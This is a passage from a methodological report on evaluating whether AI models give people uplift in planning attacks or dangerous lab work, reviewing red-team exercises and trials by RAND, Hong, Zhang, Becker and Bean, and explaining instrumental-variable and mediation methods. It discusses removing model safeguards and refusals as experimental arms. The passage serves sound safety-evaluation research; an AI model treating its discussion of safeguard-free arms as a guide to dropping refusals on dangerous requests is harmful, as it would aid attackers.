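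Teams might not have done better without refusals. RAND's model B was more willing to discuss the task than model A, but its teams scored no higher. Even when a model doesn't refuse, wrong answers or the work of checking answers may keep scores down. Refusals explain why teams got little help, but measuring how much help the model could have given requires a test without refusals.

If poor elicitation caused the null or small effect, that result may not last even if the model never changes, because users can learn to ask better questions. Hong and colleagues cautioned against using their laboratory trial as a worst-case estimate, partly because they expect novices to become better at getting help from AI. Wrong answers and time spent checking depend more on the model's reliability, so an improved model could reduce both. Checking time would fall only if users noticed the improvement and checked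 less, which could take a while.

A null result is better evidence that the tested model adds little risk if it occurred because AI offers no advantage over the internet. The result only compares the model with what people can already find online, so it doesn't show that the online material is safe. It could also become outdated once models can do things that a search can't, such as finding the flaw in a particular team's plan.

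When AI helps only with the easier steps, its small effect on overall success is reassuring only as long as the hardest step stays hard. In the earlier calculation, AI's improvement to the first step added one percentage point to overall success. If a hired specialist or a different tool raised the second step's chance from 0.05 to 0.5, the same improvement would add ten percentage points, taking overall success from 35% to 45%, with no change to the AI system.

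If a null or small effect is due to an insensitive score, AI use in the control arm or chance, the study hasn't measured the benefit of AI well enough to support a claim that the benefit is small.

### The objection that any null result can be explained

A null or small effect has so many possible explanations that researchers can nearly always find one that fits. Mouton and colleagues suggested that one model's lower scores might have come from too little checking or from too much. People with opposing views could also find support for their explanations in the same long logs. Those who believe AI is dangerous may blame refusals for a null result, while those who think it harmless may say that the internet already contained everything useful.

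Researchers who check many explanations of a null or small effect can easily find one that looks plausible even if all of them are false. If they consider ten false explanations, and each independently has a 20% chance of appearing to be supported by the records, the probability that at least one looks plausible is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

Zhang and colleagues found no clear benefit from AI on one of their eight sets of tasks, where novices with AI scored 0.534 and those without it scored 0.582, which they describe as statistically similar. They suggest that AI added little because they had given participants the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. This is plausible, but they also report that they accidentally left out a required part of the instructions and that models sometimes refused to help. We can't tell from the scores alone which of these mattered. Repeating these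 tasks without supplying the paper would test their explanation.

Before the exercise begins, researchers can write down the possible explanations for a null or small effect and the records each predicts. *Study protocol for a process evaluation of a cluster randomised controlled trial*, for example, sets out in advance the questions and methods for evaluating a trial in Irish primary care that aimed to reduce unsuitable prescribing. Kane likewise recommends registering the checks for each alternative explanation, so that researchers can't use them to hunt for a significant result.

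The predictions should be precise enough to be proven wrong. For example, researchers can test the prediction that AI teams will match control teams on steps where the system refused and outperform them on steps where it answered, but "refusals reduced the benefit of AI" is too vague. If AI teams do no better than control teams on the steps where the system answered, refusals can't be the whole explanation. Researchers can also set thresholds, such as defining "little use" as consulting the AI system on fewer than a quarter of the steps that experts rated important.

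Coders should also finish their work before they learn the scores. Moore and colleagues recommend analysing and reporting process data before the trial's results are available, where possible, and stating clearly which explanations came afterwards. They note that this is easier with separate teams for process and outcomes. Coders could also predict which arm will score higher, and why, before seeing the scores. A correct prediction would give some support to their reading of the logs, although a guess between two arms would be right half the time.

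Positive results need as much scrutiny as null ones. Moore and colleagues describe a Welsh scheme in which primary care staff referred patients to exercise professionals at leisure centres. Physical activity improved, but the evaluators found that the professionals had delivered some parts of the scheme poorly, including goal setting and motivational interviewing, a counselling technique meant to draw out a person's own reasons to change. The evaluators analysed interviews before they knew the outcome, and these suggested that patients found motivation elsewhere, such as in one another's support. A later analysis linked the increase in activity to a change in motivation. Without the process evaluation, it would have been easy to credit the poorly delivered counselling for that change.

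A high score in the AI arm could similarly come from an unusually strong team, help from staff, or judges who were impressed by fluent writing. Control teams may also have put in less effort. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that incentives can dramatically affect performance, and people who learn they won't get the AI system may lose interest.

Surprising results tend to attract more scrutiny than expected ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, found that programmers took longer when they were allowed to use AI, although the programmers and outside experts had forecast the opposite. The researchers then examined 21 possible reasons, including flaws in their own experiment. They found evidence for five and against six, and left the other ten unresolved. They might not have looked as hard for flaws if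 AI had sped the programmers up, but their method is still a good model for team exercises because they published the evidence on each reason instead of choosing a favourite.

### What the remedies leave unsolved

Written predictions can't cover causes that nobody foresaw. If the logs show an unexpected pattern, researchers should report it as a hypothesis for another study, because the records that suggested an explanation can't also serve as an independent test of it.

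Blinding is incomplete too, because coders, like observers, can usually tell which teams had AI. Zhang and colleagues used language models to label participants' written answers without telling the models which group each answer came from. But answers from people with AI were about 22 percentage points more likely to contain step-by-step lists, so the style may have revealed the group. Coders who read a finished plan can also form their own opinion of its quality, even if they aren't told the score.

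Several explanations may be true at once. A refusal early in the week can discourage a team from using the AI system, send it back to the web and leave it with less time to check what it finds there. Coders can describe this sequence, but they can't tell how much of the missing benefit each step explains, because each depends on the one before. Becker and colleagues call their own analysis speculative. Even with 246 programming tasks and many hours of screen recordings, they had too little data to compare so many subgroups reliably, and an exercise with a dozen teams has far less.

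Deciding when the evidence is strong enough to rule out an explanation is also a matter of judgement, and Kane acknowledges that researchers' preferences may influence it. Independent reviewers can help, particularly if some expected AI to be useful and others didn't, though the two groups may still disagree.

The most direct way to test an explanation is to run another experiment that changes the suspected cause. If refusals seem to explain a null result, researchers can add an arm that uses the same model without safeguards. If poor elicitation seems more likely, they can train some teams to prompt well. Each new arm needs enough teams to detect a difference, and a study too small to measure the effect of AI will usually also be too small to measure the effect of safeguards or training.

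## What usage records explained in trials with individuals

Trials with individuals can come closer to the sample sizes that such tests need, because every participant supplies a result. Their usage records are also easier to interpret, because the person who asks the AI system a question also reads the answer and acts on it. Researchers don't have to reconstruct who passed what to whom. Four recent trials, covering laboratory work, biology questions, software development and medical decisions, used such records to explain why people with AI did worse than the AI systems' abilities would suggest.

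### Laboratory novices: faster progress, no more completions

Hong and colleagues gave their 153 novices up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. Participants worked alone on five tasks, for which staff gave them goals but no methods. Unlike in the Los Alamos pilot, nobody helped those who got stuck. Participants also had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before the researchers assigned them to arms. The AI arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous exchanges, so refusals were probably less of an obstacle than in RAND's exercise.

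The main result depended on very few people. Four of the 77 participants in the AI arm completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the control arm, so one more success with AI would have made the counts equal. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. Because the actual rates were much lower, the trial had only a 73% chance of detecting even a tripling of the odds of success. Chance therefore remains a possible explanation of the null result, and the usage logs cannot rule it out.

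The AI arm's lead at 21 of 22 monitored steps is less conclusive than it sounds because the steps were not independent. They belonged to four tasks, and participants had to pass a task's early steps to reach the later ones, so an early lead tended to carry over. Hong and colleagues had also registered one milestone per task in advance. The AI arm led on three of these and was practically level on the fourth (13.0% against 13.2%). The clearest gain was in a cell-culture task, which 68.8% of participants completed with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059). The AI arm also completed this task about six days sooner on average.

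Given the logs, low AI use is unlikely to explain the result for the AI arm as a whole. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, ran fewer web searches than the control arm, and spent more time with AI than on any single website. But individual use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

Heavy users were not clearly more successful at the cell-culture task. An increase of one standard deviation in use went with 1.39 times the odds of success, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 2.73. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple relationship between use and success, but the interval is too wide to rule out a strong one. Even a clear link might not show that AI use caused success. Token counts are also a crude measure of use, since a long, useless answer counts for more than a short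 one that solves the problem.

According to the article, 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, so many novices may have missed a useful way to get help with things they could see but not describe. However, the image counts cover only the OpenAI and Google models, because the researchers could not export files from Anthropic's Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of all tokens. Anyone who sent images only to Claude would appear in the data as having sent none, so the true share of non-uploaders is at most 40%.

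The best evidence about what went wrong comes from a task in which participants had to select materials before they could start. The AI arm submitted its first requests sooner than the control arm, but was no better at requesting the correct materials. The transcripts suggest this was because the models often recommended the wrong ones, although participants had little trouble getting step-by-step instructions for the cell-culture task.

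Hong and colleagues report this pattern for the whole arm. To show that wrong advice caused a particular wrong request, they would have to match each request to the participant's earlier conversations. Some participants may have misread good advice or submitted a request before they finished checking. Participants in the control arm chose the right materials at a similar rate, so the AI's errors may have replaced mistakes novices would have made anyway.

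The records don't show whether better prompts would have produced better recommendations. Hong and colleagues consider two explanations for the gap between the models' high benchmark scores and the trial's results, and both may be true. Benchmarks may exaggerate how useful a model is to a novice, or the novices may have been poor at getting help that the models could have given.

AI use in the control arm is unlikely to have hidden a large benefit from AI. The researchers blocked AI tools on the study's devices and network, and only four control participants reported using one, though seven others gave no answer. These self-reports could miss some use at home, but it would take a lot of unreported use to hide a benefit that large.

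Between the second and eighth weeks, participants in the AI arm became less convinced that AI was helping them, while those in the control arm became more convinced that it would have helped. Both arms reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the AI arm's disappointment to the models' limitations rather than the difficulty of the work. This is plausible, but the two arms were answering different questions, because the control arm could only imagine using a tool that the AI arm had used for weeks. The AI arm may also have started with unrealistic hopes. Its declining belief is weak evidence that AI didn't help, since the same people were ahead at nearly every monitored step.

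Participants in both arms named YouTube as a helpful resource more often than any other. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn some laboratory skills more easily from a demonstration than from text. If so, a model that gives correct written advice might still add little to what a novice can find in a video. The survey answers are consistent with this idea, but the trial didn't test it.

### Biology questions: novices who scored below their models

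Zhang and colleagues found a large benefit from AI, so the question for their usage records is different. They studied 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks. Ten had no science background and alternated between working with and without AI over two months. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and most did a single task in one arm.

The headline result is that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" than those without it. That figure is a ratio of odds (correct answers divided by incorrect ones). Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, which is about 3.4 times as high. The gap between the two ratios is small when success is rare and grows as success becomes more common.

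Models working alone often scored even higher than novices with AI. On a test of molecular biology techniques, novices with AI scored 0.253, compared with 0.492 for a model alone. On a broader test of practical research skills, the scores were 0.422 and 0.605. Part of the gap may come from the choice of model. The model-only scores appear to be those of the best performer, which researchers can identify afterwards but a novice has to guess. Even so, a novice who pasted each question into a good model and submitted its answer would probably have beaten the average participant.

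The pattern reversed on one test of very difficult questions, where novices with AI scored 0.278 and the best model scored 0.211. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is particularly useful on open-ended questions. But a few participants found questions from this test posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. Some of the novices' advantage could therefore have come from published answers.

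Zhang and colleagues suggest that novices usually fell short of the models because they underused good advice. They report that 83.1% of participants with AI tried to verify its output and that 51.9% were unsure which model to believe when comparing answers. One participant's notes describe two models disagreeing about a laboratory problem, which the participantDid outside research to resolve. Such caution is sensible, but it can lower novices' scores if it leads them to reject correct answers. Underuse is only a partial explanation, because the paper also describes participants as generally deferring to the models.

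The percentages for these behaviours come mainly from what participants wrote about their work, which a language model then labelled, even though the platform logged nearly all of their queries. A participant who checked every answer without mentioning it would not count as having verified anything. The percentages also can't be simple shares of the 57 participants. They match fractions of 77 (64/77 is 83.1%, and 40/77 is 51.9%), so some participants probably count more than once, perhaps once for each set of tasks.

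The label "LLM refusal" raises a further doubt because it appears for 24.7% of the AI group and 22.1% of the control group, although control participants had no language model that could refuse them. The published codebook defines the other 21 labels but not this one. It may record cases in which the labelling model refused to process a passage about biology. If so, much of the material was only partly labelled, and the figures may understate behaviours such as struggling with safeguards, which would make the reported 89.6% of participants with no indication of such difficulty too high.

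Zhang and colleagues also looked for the source of AI's benefit. Using a statistical model, they estimate that AI raised the share of responses describing the correction of a major error by 37.2 percentage points (confidence interval 5.6 to 66.5). They suggest that catching errors may explain more of the improvement than explanations or information gathering. However, only 16.9% of the AI group and 10.3% of the control group had any response labeled as describing such a correction. They warn against comparing the groups using these raw figures, but a 37-point increase is hard to reconcile with such low percentages.

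The checkpoints provide firmer evidence. Every 30 minutes, participants had to submit their current best answer and their confidence in it. On most sets of tasks, the AI group's scores kept improving, while the control group's hardly changed. This suggests that people with AI gained from continued work and did not simply copy a first answer. The scores don't show whether the later improvement came from new answers, from checking, or from comparing models.

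Researchers could use the chat logs to better distinguish poor elicitation from disbelief. For each wrong answer, they could check whether the right one had appeared in the participant's conversations. If it had, the participant probably rejected or misunderstood it. If it hadn't, the model may have lacked the answer or the participant may not have asked well. The model's score when working alone would help researchers tell which. The checkpoints would also show whether participants had the right answer earlier and then abandoned it.

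### Software developers: slower work that felt faster

The developer trial by Becker and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had few participants but detailed records. Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most programmers used a code editor with built-in AI and Claude models from early 2025.

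Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, so a debrief alone would have wrongly suggested that AI saved time.

To see how developers spent their time, the researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in units of about ten seconds. They noted whether the developer was writing code, testing, searching for information, prompting AI, waiting for it, reviewing its output or doing nothing visible. After discarding recordings that were faulty, involved cheating, or differed in length by more than 20% from the time the developer had reported, they analysed 84 hours from 74 tasks.

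With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information. They spent time prompting, waiting and reviewing instead, and were idle somewhat more often. Waiting took about 4% of their time, and reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that is roughly 5 minutes of waiting and 11 of reviewing. These minutes don't explain the slowdown by themselves, because AI may have saved time on coding and added time elsewhere, but waiting was too brief to be the main cause.

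The researchers also used the recordings to check whether developers had followed the rules. In 54 labelled recordings, they found three cases of a developer using AI on a task where it was forbidden. Developers did not use AI in 16.4% of the labelled tasks where it was allowed. The researchers therefore counted cheating and underuse among the six factors unlikely to explain the slowdown. The recordings are stronger evidence than answers to a survey question about rule-breaking, because participants may forget that they broke a rule or prefer not to admit it.

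The five factors that Becker and colleagues consider likely causes are:

- developers' excessive optimism about AI
- their familiarity with the projects
- the size and complexity of the projects
- the AI's unreliability
- its failure to use unwritten knowledge about the projects

The evidence for these explanations is uneven. Familiarity has some support from a comparison within the trial, since the slowdown was greater on tasks that developers knew more about. Developers' behaviour supports unreliability, since they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and most reported making major changes to its code. The case for project size rests largely on developers' opinions, because the trial had no small projects to compare with its large, mature ones.

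Developers were free not to use AI even when the rules allowed it, so a tool that slowed them down should have done little harm once they noticed. In this explanation, they had no reason to stop using it because they believed it was saving them time. Their forecasts and later estimates are direct evidence of this belief. We can only guess how much less they would have used AI had they known it was slowing them down.

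Becker and colleagues also considered whether heavier AI use had caused the slowdown. Some developers said they had used AI more than usual because they were in an experiment. But developers who reported normal use slowed down by a similar amount, so the researchers classed the evidence as unclear. Misuse studies could make the same comparison between participants who report heavier use and those who report normal use.

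The slowdown applies to experienced people working on familiar projects with the AI tools of early 2025. According to the paper, more reliable or better-used systems would probably speed up the same kind of work, so its figure is a poor guide to current tools. The mismatch between people's perceived and measured speed is more widely relevant, because it concerns how well they can judge their own pace. Participants in the laboratory trial lost faith in AI while making somewhat faster progress, so people can either overestimate or underestimate how much AI helps them.

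### Medical decisions: information lost in conversation

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether language models help people without medical training make decisions about their health. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024, since updated) summarises the results. The trial had 1,298 participants and ten medical scenarios. People who used one of three language models were no better than the control group at choosing an appropriate course of action and worse at identifying relevant conditions, although the models did well on their own.

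The analysis found that people and models exchanged incomplete information, and that people had difficulty using the models' suggestions. In a hypothetical case of the first problem, someone with a headache tells a chatbot about the pain but leaves out a stiff neck because it seems unrelated, so the chatbot can't take it into account. In a case of the second, another person mentions both symptoms and gets a list of four possible causes, with the serious one third, but picks the more familiar cause at the top.

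Transcripts work well for finding such losses when every participant works from a fixed scenario. An analyst can check which facts from the scenario the participant gave the model, whether the model named the right condition, and whether the participant's final answer included it. The models also performed well on their own, so a simple lack of medical knowledge is unlikely to explain the losses.

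It is harder to tell how much each loss contributed. People might have misjudged the suggestions even if they had described every symptom, and a single clear recommendation from the models might still have been wrong because the description was incomplete. In a further trial, researchers could give some participants a checklist of facts to report and others answers in a simpler form, then see which change improves their decisions.

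Medical training may not close the gap. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* also describes a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024) with 50 physicians. Access to a language model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model performed strongly alone. Doctors presumably know which symptoms to mention, so their difficulty may lie more in weighing the model's answer against their own judgement.

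### Which explanations the records supported

An explanation has direct support when the records show the proposed cause at work, such as a wrong recommendation followed by a wrong choice. It is merely consistent with the records when they would look much the same if the explanation were false. By this standard, the four trials compare as follows:

| Trial | Direct support | Only consistent with the records |
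|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Models often recommended wrong materials, and faster requests were no more often correct | Novices prompted poorly; demonstrations teach practical skills better than text |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices with AI kept improving during a task | Novices fell short of the models because they distrusted good answers |
| Becker and colleagues | Developers spent time prompting and reviewing, and rejected most AI suggestions | Large projects and unwritten knowledge made AI less useful |
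| Bean and colleagues | People and models exchanged incomplete information, and people had trouble using suggestions | Fixing either problem would close the gap |

Even the explanations with direct support are incomplete. The records show that a problem occurred, and sometimes how often, but not how much better the result would have been without it. For example, developers lost time reviewing AI output, but they might have lost more by accepting it unchecked.

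The trials were also better at ruling out explanations than at confirming them. Prompt counts made it unlikely that participants in the laboratory trial had generally neglected the AI system, and screen recordings made this unlikely for the developers. To support claims about elicitation or trust, researchers would need to know what would have happened if people had asked or reacted differently, but none of the four trials randomly varied how people asked questions or how far they relied on the answers.

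When a model does better alone than with a user, the scores don't show whether users failed to draw out good answers, disbelieved the answers they got, or chose a weaker model. Analysts in the medical trial had evidence about the conversations themselves, but the explanation Zhang and colleagues published relies mainly on what participants wrote about their conversations.

### What doesn't carry over to teams

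In these trials, information passed from one person to a model and back. In a team with a single operator, it also has to pass from the other members to the operator and back. If, hypothetically, each transfer preserved 90% of what mattered, two transfers would preserve 81% and four about 66%. But a team can also repair losses, for instance when a colleague overhears the question and adds a missing fact. The rate at which individuals lose information may therefore overestimate or underestimate the rate for teams.

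A novice working alone has nobody to point out that the AI system has recommended the wrong material. An attack-planning team may include someone who knows the subject, as RAND intended, and that person could reject the advice in seconds. But if the most respected member accepts a wrong answer, the others may stop questioning it. Researchers therefore need to record how members react to each other as well as to the AI system.

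Waiting and reviewing also affect teams differently. A lone developer's work may stop while they wait for an answer, but a team's other members can continue with theirs. Reviewing may take more working time in a team, because three people who discuss a doubtful answer for 20 minutes use an hour between them. A planning study that copied METR's activity labels would have to apply them to each member separately.

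Effects were also easier to measure in the trials. Becker and colleagues could switch AI access on and off between tasks, so 16 people produced 246 results. This doesn't work for a single plan that develops over several weeks. A team that learns something from AI on Monday still knows it on Tuesday, after the researchers have taken the system away. The steps also depend on one another, so a change in one alters the problem the team faces in the next.

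Finally, researchers in the laboratory, biology and medical trials could judge success against fixed criteria, which many planning decisions lack.

Team exercises could still adopt the checkpoints that Zhang and colleagues used. At fixed times, each member would separately record the team's current choice on every major decision and their confidence in it. These entries would show when people changed their minds much more precisely than a debrief would, and would also show when members had different ideas of what the team had decided. The checkpoints might also prompt discussions the team would not otherwise have had, so both arms would need the same ones.

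## Estimating effects from how much teams used AI

With a usage log and a score for every team, researchers can check whether the teams that used AI most wrote the best plans. This comparison is natural after a null result, but it can't show whether using AI helped, because researchers assign access to AI at random but teams choose how much to use it.

### Why random assignment covers access but not use

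Statisticians define an effect by comparing a unit's potential outcomes, the results it would have under different conditions. Let Y(1) be the score a team's plan would receive if the team had access to AI, and Y(0) its score without access. The effect of access on that team is Y(1) − Y(0). *A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis* (Imai, Keele and Tingley, 2010) explains that even a randomised experiment can't reveal the effect on a single unit, because researchers see only one of its two outcomes. The experiment can estimate the average effect, because random assignment doesn't depend on how good a team is. Apart from chance differences, the control arm's average score is what the AI arm would have averaged without AI.

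How much each team uses AI is not randomly assigned, so heavy and light users may differ in skill. In a hypothetical example, half of the teams are skilled and would score 5 without AI, and the other half are unskilled and would score 3. Heavy use of AI adds 0.5 points to a plan's score, and light use adds nothing. The skilled teams use AI lightly because they already know what to do, and the unskilled teams use it heavily. Heavy users therefore average 3.5 and light users 5.0, so AI appears to lower scores even though it raises them. The gap of −1.5 points combines a true effect of +0.5 with a skill difference of −2.0.

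Researchers could analyse this exercise in several ways:

| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users against light users | 3.5 − 5.0 | −1.5 |
| Heavy users against the whole control arm | 3.5 − 4.0 | −0.5 |
| Whole AI arm against whole control arm | 4.25 − 4.0 | +0.25 |

Only the last comparison keeps the randomly assigned groups intact, and it gives the access effect. Dropping the light users from the AI arm because they hardly received the treatment also removes all the skilled teams from that arm but not from the other.

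The error can also exaggerate AI's benefit. If the skilled teams had been the heavy users, they would have scored 5.5 and the others 3.0, making the benefit look like 2.5 points, five times its real size.

Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring skill before the exercise, for instance by having every team plan a harmless event, and then comparing heavy and light users of similar skill. This only works if some skilled teams use AI heavily and some unskilled teams don't. It also doesn't account for traits the test missed, such as persistence. A team may also turn to AI in week five because its plan is already failing. Its heavy use is then a result of the poor plan, and no test in week one would have predicted it.

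### Heavy users in the laboratory trial

The same problem affects Hong and colleagues' argument that heavier AI users did no better in their laboratory trial. They planned most of their subgroup analyses before they knew who was in which arm, but not the analysis of AI use. They measured use by both tokens and uploaded images. A one-standard-deviation increase in image uploads was associated with 0.95 times the odds of completing the cell-culture task (confidence interval 0.59 to 1.52).

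Their data include a test of non-verbal reasoning, which is plausibly equivalent to skill in the invented example. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on it had 1.91 times the odds of completing the same task (1.24 to 2.94). The comparison between heavy and light users would understate the benefit of AI if good reasoners used it less because they needed less help, and overstate it if they used it more because they were quicker to see what it could do. Adjusting for the test scores would help, but only 127 of the 153 participants took the test, and they took it at the end of the study.

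One standard deviation more YouTube searches was associated with 1.45 times the odds of success (0.96 to 2.18), close to the 1.39 for AI tokens. Diligent participants probably search more, prompt more and practise more, so these similar figures are weak evidence that videos and AI help about equally. The argument that heavy AI users did no better is open to the same objection.

Attendance can also introduce selection. When Hong and colleagues included everyone, the AI arm led by 13.6 percentage points on the cell-culture task (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, it led by 17.2 points (p = 0.025). The second result is statistically significant, but people decided whether to keep attending after they knew their arm. Similar numbers dropped out of the analysis in each arm (12 control, 13 AI), which is somewhat reassuring, but the dropouts could still have differed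 between arms, for example if AI kept struggling participants interested and bored the able ones.

### The effect among teams that use AI when they have it

Researchers can estimate an effect of use without comparing users with non-users. Suppose half of the teams would use AI if they had access, and the other half would ignore it. Nobody in the control arm can use it. If access does nothing for teams that ignore AI, the access effect is an average of the effect on users and zero:

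access effect = 0.5 × (effect on users) + 0.5 × 0

An access effect of 0.4 points therefore implies an effect on users of

0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

The rule also works in the example with skilled and unskilled teams. The access effect there was 0.25 and half of the AI arm used AI heavily, so the rule gives the correct effect of heavy use, 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. Researchers don't need to know which control teams would have used AI heavily, because random assignment makes the share of such teams about the same in both arms.

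If some control teams also use AI, the divisor becomes the share of users in the AI arm minus the share in the control arm. In the laboratory trial, 75 of 77 people in the AI arm used the tools, and dividing the 13.6-point lead by that share raises it to about 14 points. Four control participants admitted to using AI. Subtracting their share of the control arm from the divisor raises the lead to just under 15 points, so the correction is small.

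Dividing by the share of users also widens the confidence interval. With six teams in each arm and a standard deviation of 1.2 points in scores, an access effect of 0.4 has a 95% interval from about −1.1 to +1.9. The estimate of 0.8 for users then has an interval from about −2.3 to +3.9, which still includes zero.

This is the simplest case of a method called instrumental variables, in which random assignment is the "instrument" that shifts use. Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1993), in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, set out the assumptions it needs. Apart from random assignment, they are:

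- One team's assignment doesn't affect another team's score. This fails if an AI team passes a useful answer to friends in the control arm.
- Access affects the score only through use. This fails if access changes how a team works even when nobody consults the AI system.
- Access leads at least some teams to use AI. If hardly any do, the division magnifies every small error.
- No team uses AI only when it is denied access. This could fail if a team would leave a monitored, heavily restricted system alone but, if assigned to the control arm, would secretly use a commercial chatbot.

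Angrist and Imbens (1995), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, showed that a valid instrument is not enough without the last condition or a similar one. If some teams do the reverse of their assignment, their results enter the average with the wrong sign.

The second assumption is the most doubtful in team exercises. Suppose the control teams are disappointed not to have AI and their scores fall by 0.2 points. The access effect rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and the estimated effect on users rises from 0.8 to 1.2, although AI is no more useful than before. Access can also change how teams divide the work. Teams that expect AI to handle the background research may not assign that research to anyone, then never use AI and have to catch up. If this lowers scores by 0.2 points in the half of teams that have access but don't use it, the access effect is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5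 × 0.2 = 0.3, and the estimate for users falls to 0.6. Debriefs with these teams are valuable because members can describe how they organised the work and why.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as use. If they set the threshold at 100 prompts, a team that got a crucial answer from its third prompt counts as a non-user, and the estimate attributes its gain to the heavy users. A threshold of one prompt avoids this error but groups teams that briefly tried the AI with teams that relied on it. Angrist and Imbens, in *Two-Stage Least Squares Estimation of Average Causal Effects in Models with Variable Treatment Intensity*, extended the method to treatments that vary in amount. If access raised scores by 0.4 points and teams with access sent an average of 200 prompts, the estimated effect would be 0.002 points per prompt. This average doesn't predict the effect of another 200 prompts,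 because early prompts may matter a great deal and later ones may add nothing.

Even if every assumption holds, the result applies only to teams that chose to use this system in this exercise. Teams that ignored it might have gained more, or less, if someone had persuaded them to try it.

### Mediation analysis

Researchers often want to know how access to AI made a difference, as well as how much. In mediation analysis, they divide the effect of access into an indirect effect, which passes through a chosen mediator, and a direct effect, which covers every other route.

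Let the mediator M be the number of hours a team can spend on the hardest planning step. M(1) is the number it would have with access to AI, and M(0) the number without. Adding the mediator to the notation for scores, so that Y(1, M(0)) means the score with AI access but only the hours the team would have had without it, gives

- indirect effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))
- direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

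The direct and indirect effects add up to the whole access effect. Suppose AI saves a team ten hours on easy steps, the team spends those hours on the hardest step, and each extra hour there adds 0.03 points. The indirect effect is 10 × 0.03 = 0.3 points. If the access effect is only 0.1, the direct effect must be −0.2, perhaps because errors in the AI's output spoiled other parts of the plan. Imai and colleagues point out that the total can be near zero because opposing effects like these offset each other. This would be worrying in a misuse study, since a more accurate model could remove the loss and leave the gain.

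Researchers never observe Y(1, M(0)), the score a team would get with AI but with the hours it would have had without AI. To estimate it, they look at how scores vary with hours among teams in the same arm, and they have to assume that no unmeasured factor affects both hours and scores. This is one half of an assumption called sequential ignorability. The other half, that nothing influenced who got access, holds because of random assignment. Random assignment doesn't guarantee the first half, because a well-organised team may both save more hours and write a better plan.

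Measuring how organised teams are beforehand would help, but a long exercise keeps producing new common causes. Morale in week two may affect a team's hours and its score, and access to AI may have affected morale. Imai and colleagues warn that researchers can't adjust for a factor that arises after assignment, even one they have measured, without making a further assumption. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018) write in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* that the general problem "breaks" the experimental design because it mixes in data that nobody randomised.

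Imai and colleagues illustrate the method with a trial of 1,801 unemployed people in the United States. One group attended job-search workshops and the other received a booklet. The workshops raised participants' confidence in their job search by 0.10 points on a five-point scale. This gain in confidence reduced depression by an estimated 0.016 points on another five-point scale, with a confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.03. When the researchers instead used instrumental variables, which requires assuming that the workshops worked only through confidence, the estimated reduction was 0.047 points and no longer statistically significant. Both estimates used the same data, so the threefold difference comes from the assumptions.

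Since the data can't rule out a hidden common cause, Imai and colleagues calculate how strong one would have to be to change the result. They measure its strength by the correlation between the parts of the mediator and the outcome that the statistical models leave unexplained. In the workshop trial, the estimated indirect effect fell to zero at a correlation of about 0.17 in size by one calculation and 0.25 by another. The confidence interval already included zero at 0.06 and 0.09. A single unmeasured trait would produce a correlation of 0.17 if it explained 17% of the remaining variation in both confidence and depression. In an attack-planning exercise, team skill could easily explain more than 17% of the remaining variation in both hours saved and plan quality.

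Sensitivity analysis shows the uncertainty but doesn't remove it. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2012), in *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms*, show that without the assumption about hidden causes, a single ordinary experiment can't even establish whether the indirect effect is positive or negative.

Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, are more pessimistic. They accept that experimenting on mediators is better than only measuring them, but argue that some threats to validity remain. An intervention meant to change one mediator may also change others. For example, paying teams to spend ten more hours on the hardest step might also make them take the whole exercise more seriously.

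Estimates can also be wrong when effects differ between teams. In a hypothetical case, AI saves half of the teams 20 hours each, but these teams can't make use of extra time. It saves the other half nothing, although each extra hour would add 0.06 points to their scores. The average saving is 10 hours and the average value of an hour is 0.03 points, so multiplying the averages gives an indirect effect of 0.3 points, when the true indirect effect is zero for every team. Randomly assigning hours as well as access to AI wouldn't fix this error, because it would yield the same two averages. *Learning about Causal Mechanisms* (2011) accepts that randomising both the treatment and the intermediate variable can't identify a mechanism, but argues that mechanisms are too important to give up on and calls for better tools. That is reasonable, provided researchers treat an estimate from mediation analysis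 as conditional on assumptions that they state and test as far as they can.

### Eight teams are eight data points

All these methods need many independent outcomes, and in a team exercise the team is the unit that supplies them. If researchers correlated AI use with plan scores across RAND's eight main AI teams, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.71 in size to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The threshold falls slowly as teams are added:

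| Number of teams | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.20 |

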